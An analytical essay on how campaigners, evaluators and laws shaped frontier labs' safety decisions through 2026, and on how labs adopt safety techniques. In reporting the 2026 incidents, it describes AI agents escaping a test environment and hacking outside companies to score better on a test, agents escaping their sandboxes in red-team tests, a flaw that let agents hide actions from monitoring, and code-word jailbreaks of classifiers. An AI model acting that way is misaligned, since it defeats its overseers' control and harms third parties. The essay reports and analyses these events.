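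Labs have delayed releasing models on their own initiative. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research, partly to avoid adding to the AI race. It released the model a year later, after ChatGPT had made holding back seem less worthwhile. Each delay applied to one model and lasted only until the company thought waiting no longer helped.

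In September 2025 two campaigners went on hunger strike. Guido Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco for about a month and asked the company to stop its race towards AGI. Michael Trazzi, outside Google DeepMind in London, asked only that Hassabis say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other labs did the same. Neither company agreed. In January 2026, when an interviewer in Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, he said he thought so. This was close to the statement Trazzi had wanted, but nothing indicates that the strike changed Hassabis's view.

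### Why tests and documents did better than halts

| Kind of request | Who asked, and for what | Decision | Did it last? | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | ARC Evals: access to GPT-4 | OpenAI agreed | Yes, with less time by 2025 | Christiano's ties to OpenAI |
| Document | ARC Evals: safety policies | Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind wrote them | Yes, but with weaker promises to stop | Pressure from governments |
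| Document | Governments at Seoul: frameworks by February 2025 | 20 companies promised, 12 had published by early 2025 | Partly | ARC Evals' earlier proposal |
| Document | Bensinger and Yudkowsky: alignment plans | Anthropic and DeepMind staff published their views | Yes | ChatGPT's release |
| Statement | Center for AI Safety: a sentence on extinction | Three lab heads signed | Yes | They already believed it |
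| Power | Open Philanthropy: a board seat | OpenAI agreed | Until 2021 | The grant and friendships |
| Resources | Superalignment team: its promised computing power | Managers refused most requests | No | The quarrel over Altman |
| Conditional halt | Amodei: keep the merge-and-assist clause | Altman agreed | No, undercut within months | Microsoft's investment |
| Halt | Future of Life Institute: a six-month pause | No lab agreed | – | – |
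| Halt | Hunger strikers: stop, or promise to stop if others do | Neither company agreed | – | – |
| Attention to the risk | Yudkowsky, of Thiel and a DeepMind founder | They backed or built a lab | Yes | Ambition, expected profit |
| Attention to the risk | Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hassabis, of Musk | He co-founded OpenAI | He left in 2018 | Distrust of Google |
| A more careful lab | Amodei and colleagues, of worried funders | They founded Anthropic | Yes | Conflict with Altman |

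The labs at least partly granted every request for a test, a document or a statement. They refused both public requests to halt. In the one case where an insider fought to protect a promise to stop competing, an investment undid the promise. The labs also granted requests for power or resources, but the people who had asked later lost what they had gained.

What each request demanded of a company explains much of this. Signing a one-sentence statement takes a chief executive a few minutes. A safety policy takes months of staff time, but the clause that might stop a training run costs nothing until a model reaches the threshold, which in 2023 and 2024 seemed a long way off. A pause costs money from the first day. All the public requests to halt except Trazzi's also meant stopping without any way to check on rivals. Trazzi asked for a promise that would bind DeepMind only if the others stopped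 too.

The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because people hear about it when a campaigner publicly asks for a halt and fails, but an employee who quietly persuades a manager to delay a model for a month may never tell anyone. The delays of GPT-2 and Claude suggest that such conversations can work, at least when the company loses little by waiting.

A high success rate is also a poor reason to prefer small requests. Wentworth's warning about small improvements applies to a campaigner with a long list of published frameworks. If a halt at the right moment would prevent a catastrophe, a 2 percent chance of getting one could be worth more than a dozen guaranteed documents. The documents and tests are valuable only if they later change a decision. Anthropic's policy did this in May 2025, when it required stronger protections against biological weapons. ARC Evals' staff gained experience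 and a reputation from their few months with GPT-4, and three years later the organisation, by then called METR, was negotiating for access close to an employee's.

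## What moved the companies to pause and admit outside evaluators in 2026

METR's new access was one of several concessions the labs made in 2026. OpenAI paused training twice, and Anthropic postponed its next model. Until then the labs had refused every public request to halt, so the year is the best test so far of whether outsiders can influence safety decisions. Their influence is hard to isolate, though, because security failures, resignations, new laws and preparations for stock-market listings all came within a few months of one another.

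| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into outside companies |
| 28 July | More than 1,200 lab employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| By 18 August | OpenAI pauses frontier training |
| 6 September | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warns against racing |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon says he is leaving Anthropic |
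| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slower pace and promises embedded evaluators, and Altman promises them too |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models again |
| 29 September | Technology executives and President Trump present the White House accord |
| Around 1 October | OpenAI resumes training and dismisses three safety researchers |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces METR's access |
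| 16 November | OpenAI announces agreements with four assessors |
| 30 November | Anthropic postpones its next model |

### OpenAI's two pauses

The July disclosure was about agents that left a locked test environment and broke into Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs, to score better on a cybersecurity test. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. Axios reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) confirmed on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety.

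The attack explains this pause very well. Altman named it as the cause, the pause followed soon afterwards, and OpenAI also shut down the unreleased research model involved. No campaigner had to persuade him. However, outsiders can't check how much training stopped. Altman spoke of training in general, while Axios later reported that OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September.

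Outsiders may have contributed indirectly to the pause. Several safety experts told Fortune that the attack might have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company has promised to pause until it has better controls. ARC Evals, an outside group, proposed such policies in 2023, so if OpenAI paused because of its policy, that proposal contributed to the decision. But OpenAI had not confirmed that the attack reached that level, and Altman's account suggests that he was reacting to the shock.

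OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. To test its repairs, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found further weaknesses, and some escaped. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

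OpenAI did not announce until 23 October that it had resumed training, so for three weeks anyone who relied on its public statements would have thought the pause was still in force. OpenAI had also decided for itself what it needed to fix and whether it had succeeded. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported several vulnerabilities that they had found in OpenAI's internal systems in an earlier review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

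A company can pause for a security fault relatively easily, because its engineers know roughly what to repair and its managers can expect an end date. Campaigners who want a halt until alignment is solved are asking for something much harder, because nobody knows how long that would take. OpenAI's 11-day pause is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to them.

### Anthropic's worries came first

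On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios. This was almost seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, so the attack on Hugging Face cannot have prompted the call. Anthropic cited its own measurements, which showed Claude writing more than 80 percent of the company's code, and warned that AI might be getting close to building its successors without meaningful human oversight.

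By September, Amodei could also cite the attack, and he gave both reasons for wanting to slow down. Outsiders can't check which mattered more to him, but METR has since checked whether the first was true. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and published its results on 5 November. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought most of the acceleration came from AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

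The scores come from Anthropic's own version of a public index, and some of the other evidence is weaker. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and a twelvefold gain is hard to reconcile with research going only twice as fast. Still, Amodei was right that AI was speeding up his company's research.

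He also had commercial reasons to want common rules. In June and July, Nolan reports, Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of a model because officials were worried about what it could do. A company losing weeks of sales to unpredictable government decisions may prefer an agreed system of checks, even if its leaders aren't afraid of extinction.

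### What the employees' letter and a resignation added

Company leaders were involved in the letter *Pacing the Frontier* from the start. Its signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, Shengjia Zhao (Meta's chief scientist) and Anca Dragan (Google DeepMind's head of safety), and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but it didn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

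The letter is therefore weak evidence that employees forced their leaders to act. More likely, it showed leaders who would slow down only alongside their rivals that some of those rivals' most senior people also wanted the option to slow down together.

Coxon's resignation was much less comfortable for management. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly" and that both were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence.

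Amodei's essay appeared four days later. CNBC (2026) also reports that it came after researchers had left his company and voiced their fears. The timing fits with him answering his own staff, but he may have begun writing before Coxon spoke, and the two reasons he gives don't include the resignation. The causes also overlap, because the Hugging Face attack contributed to Coxon's decision to leave, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). If Coxon's departure then influenced Amodei, the attack affected Anthropic both directly and through that resignation.

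Pachocki could already influence decisions at OpenAI. In his essay of 6 September, *An Alien Mind*, he called it absurd to race "at all costs" once one takes the stakes seriously. OpenAI had released its new flagship model three days earlier. Two days after the essay, it announced a mathematical breakthrough by a more powerful, unreleased model. Its next known pause came after a security incident two weeks later. Pachocki may have made that pause easier to agree on, but his essay had no visible effect on the company's pace before then.

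### Why evaluators won more support than a slowdown

In his essay, Amodei proposed slowing down and promised to admit outside evaluators. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's lab backed the slowdown, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Donald Trump opposed it. Nvidia sells the chips that the labs use for training, so a slowdown would probably reduce its sales. Trump's government was afraid of losing to China.

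Neither objection applies to evaluators. Nvidia joined the White House accord 17 days later, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and Trump supported it. Among other things, the accord encourages companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. According to the Reuters story published by NDTV, AI companies present evaluators as a way to advance safely without slowing down. That makes evaluators acceptable to people who would never agree to a pause. Before 2026, the labs had also found it easier to agree to tests than to pauses.

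The accord also requires very little of companies. It is one page long and doesn't specify how they should conduct the reviews. Trump calls it "morally binding", which means that nobody can enforce it in court. A company's signature doesn't show whether it signed sincerely or to forestall a stricter law.

Stricter laws were on the way. CNBC reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills in September that involve independent organisations in verifying the safety of AI systems. Anthropic had supported the bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day he signed. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would prefer a federal requirement, and told one of the sponsors of the proposed Frontier Act that OpenAI supported the Act's provision for independent verifiers. When lawmakers are likely to require outside review, a company that starts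 early can help decide what form it takes.

The idea of outside evaluators working inside a lab predated these events. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* already drew on an "embedded red-teaming exercise", in which someone inside a company searched its systems for weaknesses as an attacker would. In one exercise described by METR, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says the company also began planning METR's 11-week study well before Amodei's pledge.

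Anthropic promised in September to do on a larger scale what METR had already done there, which is the best evidence of outside influence in 2026. The attack and the resignations help explain the timing of the promise, but not its form. Without METR's earlier work, a frightened company might have hired an ordinary security firm or published another policy.

Altman made a matching pledge on the same day as Amodei, less than two months after OpenAI had disclosed the attack. His decision is easier to explain, because refusing would have made OpenAI look careless by comparison. He may also have believed that evaluators were a good idea. His statement doesn't show which reason mattered more, but OpenAI's later contracts give some idea of how much he was willing to concede.

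### Bargaining over what evaluators may publish

The evaluators quickly tried to define the promise before the companies did. On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, whose signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for at least the following:

- Evaluators should keep full editorial control. Labs should not own them, give them other significant business or make payment depend on the findings.
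- Each company should admit several evaluators with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and to speak freely to the company's board. Redactions should be limited in time and protect only critical interests such as security and privacy.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions.
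- Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, except to data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

The companies had already accepted much of this publicly. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still privately seeking strict control over publication, according to people who spoke to Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to their rivals. Measures under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at more than one lab at a time. Anthropic said the Reuters report did not describe all its discussions accurately, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of evaluators' reports.

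By 8 October, one source said, Anthropic's position had softened. Reuters published its story the following week, so bad publicity can't have been the cause, although Anthropic may already have known that reporters were asking questions. It more likely softened because the evaluators had some bargaining power. Anthropic had publicly promised to admit credible outsiders, and there were very few to choose from. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, by CNBC's count, and it can afford to refuse a bad offer because donors had pledged it about $71 million in six months.

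The terms of 15 October met many of the forum's conditions for METR. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But METR can't see the architecture of Anthropic's models, although the forum's conditions allow exceptions only for data belonging to other people.

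Less established evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three levels, and evaluators at the lowest need the company's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, starts at the lowest level. Anthropic may expand SecureBio's rights after the review, so SecureBio has a reason to avoid annoying the company during it.

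Anthropic also pays Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, directly for its evaluation work, but says funding should eventually come from governments or a shared pool. METR took no money from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack, but an unpaid evaluator can still depend on a lab's goodwill.

For that investigation, METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report after hearing OpenAI's comments. Reuters reports that they stood by their findings but admitted that they didn't want to deter companies from inviting evaluators in after a serious incident, and that this affected how they wrote and redacted the report. Unlike a contract, such caution isn't visible to readers unless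 the evaluators mention it.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

During these talks, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to his account, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI told him only verbally and without details that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

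Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. The three fired researchers say in their letter to OpenAI's safety committees that he took care to remove sensitive details from material before he shared it, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

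OpenAI gives a very different account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it says an investigation found the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. It also alleges a breach of trust beyond anything in their letter. It says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and generally keeps employment matters private.

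Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the rules and the messages. The two accounts may describe the same events. A researcher who explains an incident to an investigator thinks he is doing his job, but a manager who reads the conversation may think the researcher is giving away secrets. If so, the dispute is about how much an employee may tell an evaluator, which is what the companies and evaluators were negotiating.

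Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR about six weeks later, so his fear was at least exaggerated. The three also warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, which the agreement doesn't address. Balesni said some colleagues worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to him or to outside groups. Evaluators learn a lot from conversations, so generous access can be much less useful when employees are frightened. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions protect evaluators from retaliation but don't mention protecting the employees who talk to them.

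### What OpenAI's assessors received

OpenAI named its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to subvert the safeguards that control them or their successors. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, is helping to monitor and debug training.

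Goodfire hardly fits the idea of an independent assessor. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, although he is glad OpenAI is getting the help. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

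The other assessors have described their terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six with "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and decides on every request for further access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports objections from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, and OpenAI's reply.

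| Term | September promise or proposed standard | November terms | OpenAI's account | Critics' account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Altman: "employee-like" | Selected models, data and records for each task | "Deep access" to the most important tools and models | Very narrow scopes, no access to the staff messaging system |
| Contact with staff | AI Evaluator Forum: candid one-to-one talks | Apollo: approved employees, with OpenAI brought in before substantive talks with others | Assessors can ask to speak to more people | Only two of the four seem free to talk to employees |
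| Duration | – | Transluce: six weeks. Apollo: four months | A first phase, which OpenAI expects to deepen | A pilot that falls short of Altman's pledge |
| Publication | OpenAI: "editorial independence" | Apollo: two reports. Transluce: only results on released models | It does not seek approval over full reports | A lab that controls access has leverage over what evaluators report |
| Redactions | OpenAI: labs may protect sensitive information | OpenAI can request them, and Apollo and Transluce can say how they affected conclusions | Redacting confidential details is standard practice | The missing details may be needed to judge the risk |

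The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce, which accepted the terms, says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI says the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord, which never called for that much access. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge and worries that the company is backing away from it.

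Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, and that restriction could matter more than the short duration. The Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased model, and a company can use such a model for months before the public hears of it. If Transluce discovers that such a model deceives its developers, it can't publish the result, but it will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A former director has testified that OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling the board, so a direct report from an outsider would be an improvement.

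Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. An attentive reader could learn something from these refusals, but probably not what the employees said.

OpenAI answers that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It intends to do a fuller assessment with Transluce in early 2027. That assessment will be a better test of its intentions than the pilot, because inexperience will no longer excuse the limits.

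Political pressure probably explains part of what OpenAI did. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in the same week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The lawsuit can't have prompted the agreements, because OpenAI had said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with assessors, but the company's lawyers may well have expected legal trouble. A company that expects a lawsuit has reasons both to invite respected evaluators and to limit what they can publish.

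### What METR's access at Anthropic revealed

METR's November study shows what deep access can achieve, although McCandlish says it was separate from the embedded evaluators Amodei had promised. Anthropic let METR read a private version of its August risk report. According to the public version, AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The public statement was accurate on the central estimate but sounded much more reassuring than the private one.

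METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not speaking for the team that did the study, held the stronger view that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

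Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. McCandlish, in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show rivals how to achieve it. He may be right, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. METR could at least say what kinds of evidence were missing, so readers know where they have to take its word.

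The study probably changed more minds outside Anthropic than inside it. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Outside the company, even well-informed people had underestimated how much AI would speed up research. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 15 to 30 percent in 2026. Mowshowitz was not very surprised, because people at the labs had been saying for months that their private information was alarming. The study gave anyone who had dismissed those warnings as advertising an independent reason to believe them.

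On the day METR published, McCandlish promised new steps to strengthen safety and security within weeks. On 30 November, Anthropic announced its six-week delay and its 14-day wait on using new models for capability research. Anthropic had recently listed on the stock market, but McCandlish's promise shows that it was already planning some kind of change before then. The 14-day wait also fits METR's findings closely, since the acceleration came from unreleased models that Anthropic used internally.

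Anthropic had the same measurements as METR and had been worried about them since June at the latest. METR's contribution to the delay was probably to make inaction more embarrassing. For most of November, the public knew from an independent source that Anthropic's research was going about twice as fast as a year earlier, while its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down.

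## Whether companies adopt safety techniques developed elsewhere

Anthropic's six-week delay will make its next model safer only if engineers use the time to build better safeguards. People who want to solve alignment first assume that companies would willingly use a good method if researchers gave them one. Thane Ruthenis doubted that the industry would accept even a 10 percent increase in computing costs. Companies have not yet had to decide whether to adopt a complete solution, but they have made that decision about many smaller techniques, and some have published what those techniques cost.

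### What gets a technique into a product

Neel Nanda's colleague Arthur Conmy runs a team at Google DeepMind that tries to turn interpretability research into tools for models with hundreds of millions of users. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the people who decide what goes into such a model care about four things:

1. *Effectiveness.* Does the technique solve the problem, and is it a problem they care about?
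2. *Side effects.* How much does it damage the model's performance on ordinary tasks?
3. *Running cost.* How much more expensive does the model become to run?
4. *Implementation cost.* How hard is it to fit the technique into the company's systems, and how many people have to agree?

Nanda thinks academics often miss the side effects of safety techniques. A monitor that blocks requests from cybercriminals must very rarely flag normal traffic, and many papers don't check this. As an invented example, suppose a model receives 100 million requests a day, 100 of them from criminals. A monitor that catches all 100 but wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand will block about 100,000 harmless requests a day, or a thousand for each criminal one. A product manager would probably refuse to use that monitor, even though an academic might be proud of its error rate.

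The running costs of safety techniques vary widely. Adding some examples of good behaviour to the fine-tuning data is almost free, while having a second large language model check every request is very expensive.

Nanda uses a hypothetical product to explain the work involved in implementing a safety technique. Anthropic once made a version of Claude that was obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge, by finding the pattern in the model's internal calculations that represented the bridge and turning it up. Suppose DeepMind did the same with the pattern for "be ethical" in Gemini, to make what Nanda calls Golden Rule Gemini. The extra arithmetic would be a minuscule fraction of the computation needed to run the model. But somebody would have to insert a new step into a complex series of calculations that engineers have optimised to run without it. Other teams that use the same code would have to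 work out whether the change could break their products, and some would object just because it might.

A classifier that only reads Gemini's output text would meet much less resistance because it leaves the model's calculations alone. So a technique that takes almost no computing power can be harder to get adopted than one that takes far more. Changing the model's basic architecture is harder still, since the people who pre-train the model would also have to agree.

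Anthropic may have tried something close to Golden Rule Gemini in June 2026. Its new model, Claude Fable 5, quietly gave worse help to users who seemed to be developing frontier AI models. LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* reports that Anthropic did this by changing prompts, adjusting parameters or using steering vectors, which push a model's internal calculations in a chosen direction. If Anthropic did use steering vectors, a sufficiently motivated company can alter a model's internals in production. Users objected to the secrecy, and Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible, but warned that this might cause more false alarms.

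Nanda advises looking for techniques that help with something other teams already want. For example, developers dislike reward hacking because it makes a model less useful, so they may support software that monitors the model's reasoning for signs of it. Once that software is running, a safety team that wants to look for more dangerous behaviour only has to ask for a small addition.

Outside researchers can rarely meet all four criteria by themselves, because they can't see some of the tests a company relies on and usually can't try a technique on the company's models. Nanda says they should aim to produce work that convinces a company's safety team to gather the rest of the evidence itself. That team then has to persuade the rest of the company.

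### A hundred requirements at once

Even a technique that meets all four criteria may have to wait. DeepMind has room for only a few safety changes at a time because of the 100 or so interacting requirements that Rohin Shah described to Wiblin. Suppose, for illustration, that a change to training has a 1 percent chance of damaging each of the 99 requirements it wasn't meant to affect. If those chances are independent, the change has a 63 percent chance of damaging at least one. If engineers make ten such changes together and the model gets worse at Hindi, they also have to find out which change caused it.

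Filters outside the model avoid much of this difficulty. Engineers can aim a filter at particular prompts and update it without producing new weights, so DeepMind mostly uses filters to respond to problems that appear after release. But Shah warns that filters won't solve everything. They can't give a model better goals, though they can stop it from explaining how to make a nerve agent.

Shah therefore thinks that his team's main difficulty is implementation. "We have a lot of ideas, we know what we need to do," he said. Over the previous year or two, the team had increasingly needed people who would do the obvious thing and get it into Gemini, rather than people who wanted to find the ideal method and write a paper about it. If he is right, DeepMind already has many good ideas waiting to be implemented, and a software engineer who joins the team may do more for safety than a researcher who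 sends it another one.

Alignment researchers disagree about how much faster adoption would help. Shah considers catastrophic misalignment plausible but doesn't expect it by default, and he thinks fairly normal machine-learning research can deal with problems as they appear. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks current methods would fail on a superintelligence, so in his view the main obstacle is still that nobody knows how to solve the problem. If he is right, faster adoption would only put inadequate methods into products sooner.

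Shah's advice to treat companies as "apathetic" also follows from the queue of possible changes. He doesn't mean it literally, and points out that DeepMind has voluntarily funded a safety team since well before he joined. Busy staff need a clear explanation more than a threat of bad publicity. Shah says the most useful outside research for DeepMind so far has been Redwood Research's work on AI control, which looks for ways to use models safely even if they can't be trusted.

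Apathy describes some refusals better than others. When OpenAI's managers turned down the Superalignment team's requests for computing power, they knew what the team wanted and had publicly promised it. They apparently preferred to use the chips for something else, so a clearer explanation probably wouldn't have helped. Shah's advice works best for requests that need little from a company besides its staff's attention.

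### Human feedback, from 2017 to ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is probably alignment research's greatest commercial success. Paul Christiano was the first author of the 2017 paper that introduced a prototype of it. According to *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, he later described the method as a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder alignment problems.

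In March 2022, OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reported how much computing power it took to train GPT-3 with human feedback. Training the original model had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a unit equal to a quadrillion operations per second for a whole day. The final run with human feedback took 60, less than 2 percent as much. That figure excludes the human raters' work and the experimental runs, but OpenAI put the total at a fraction of what it had spent to train GPT-3. The method made the model more helpful to users than making it 100 times larger would have.

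RLHF was very effective and very cheap to run, and customers could see the benefit themselves. OpenAI's researchers wrote, "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption," and they considered RLHF good news because its alignment tax was low. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had also trained with human feedback, in November 2022.

RLHF is weaker evidence that companies will use a technique just because it makes AI safer. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant thought that if alignment researchers hadn't developed RLHF, John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, would obviously have developed it or something equally good. If so, alignment researchers may only have sped up the development of something OpenAI would have wanted anyway.

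Adoption also had a downside that OpenAI's figures don't include, because a more useful product attracts investment and speeds up the race. In another exchange about *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant guessed that ChatGPT had increased total AI investment by 2 to 5 percent, which might bring AGI forward by a week or two. Another attributed a much larger share of the investment to products like ChatGPT. These are rough guesses, and human feedback was only one reason ChatGPT became popular.

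Companies have made less use of the harder methods that RLHF was supposed to lead to. In one, called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. The hope is that people could then supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Several years after the 2017 paper, alignment researchers were still remarking that no lab had deployed debate.

Debate may not have been good enough to adopt. The participant who doubted RLHF's importance also thought that most of the follow-up work hadn't worked very well with GPT-3. But even with better results, debate would not have solved an urgent problem for a product manager, because people could still judge most of a chatbot's answers without help. A technique for supervising superhuman AI may look unnecessary until shortly before a company needs it.

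### How Anthropic made its classifiers cheaper

Anthropic has documented the downsides of one safeguard, its constitutional classifiers, in unusual detail. These are AI models that check conversations with Claude and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic starts with a written list of what is allowed and forbidden, which permits a recipe for mustard, for instance, but not one for mustard gas. Claude uses the list to write many example conversations, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them.

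Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get past the prototype. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single trick that would make Claude answer all ten forbidden questions. But Anthropic acknowledged in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power, so it might not have been practical to deploy. The company then built a version that used less computing power. In a test with 10,000 computer-generated attacks, it reduced the success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent.

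Three months later, in May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* announced the classifiers as part of the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, a commercial product. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports the overhead of the first published version and of its successor.

| Version | Date | Extra computing power | Effect on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
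| Prototype | Before February 2025 | Too much for practical use | Too many refusals |
| First published version | February 2025 | 23.7% | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points |
| Version protecting Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | "Moderate" | Some false alarms expected |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | January 2026 | About 1% | 0.05% refused |

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the computing power its classifiers needed, although its first change increased it. Attackers had learned to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals, so that an answer looked innocent on its own. Anthropic trained a classifier to read each answer together with the question. This roughly halved the rate at which attackers found serious weaknesses, but it needed about 50 percent more computing power than the earlier system.

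Anthropic then split the work between a small classifier, which read everything, and a larger one, which read only the tenth or so of the traffic that the small one passed on. The small classifier used about a third as much computing power as the larger one, so the pair needed only about 43 percent of what the larger one would have used to read everything. Because the small classifier passed on suspicious exchanges instead of refusing them, fairly frequent errors were acceptable. A cheaper new model as the larger classifier, along with other improvements, cut costs to less than a fifth of the single classifier's.

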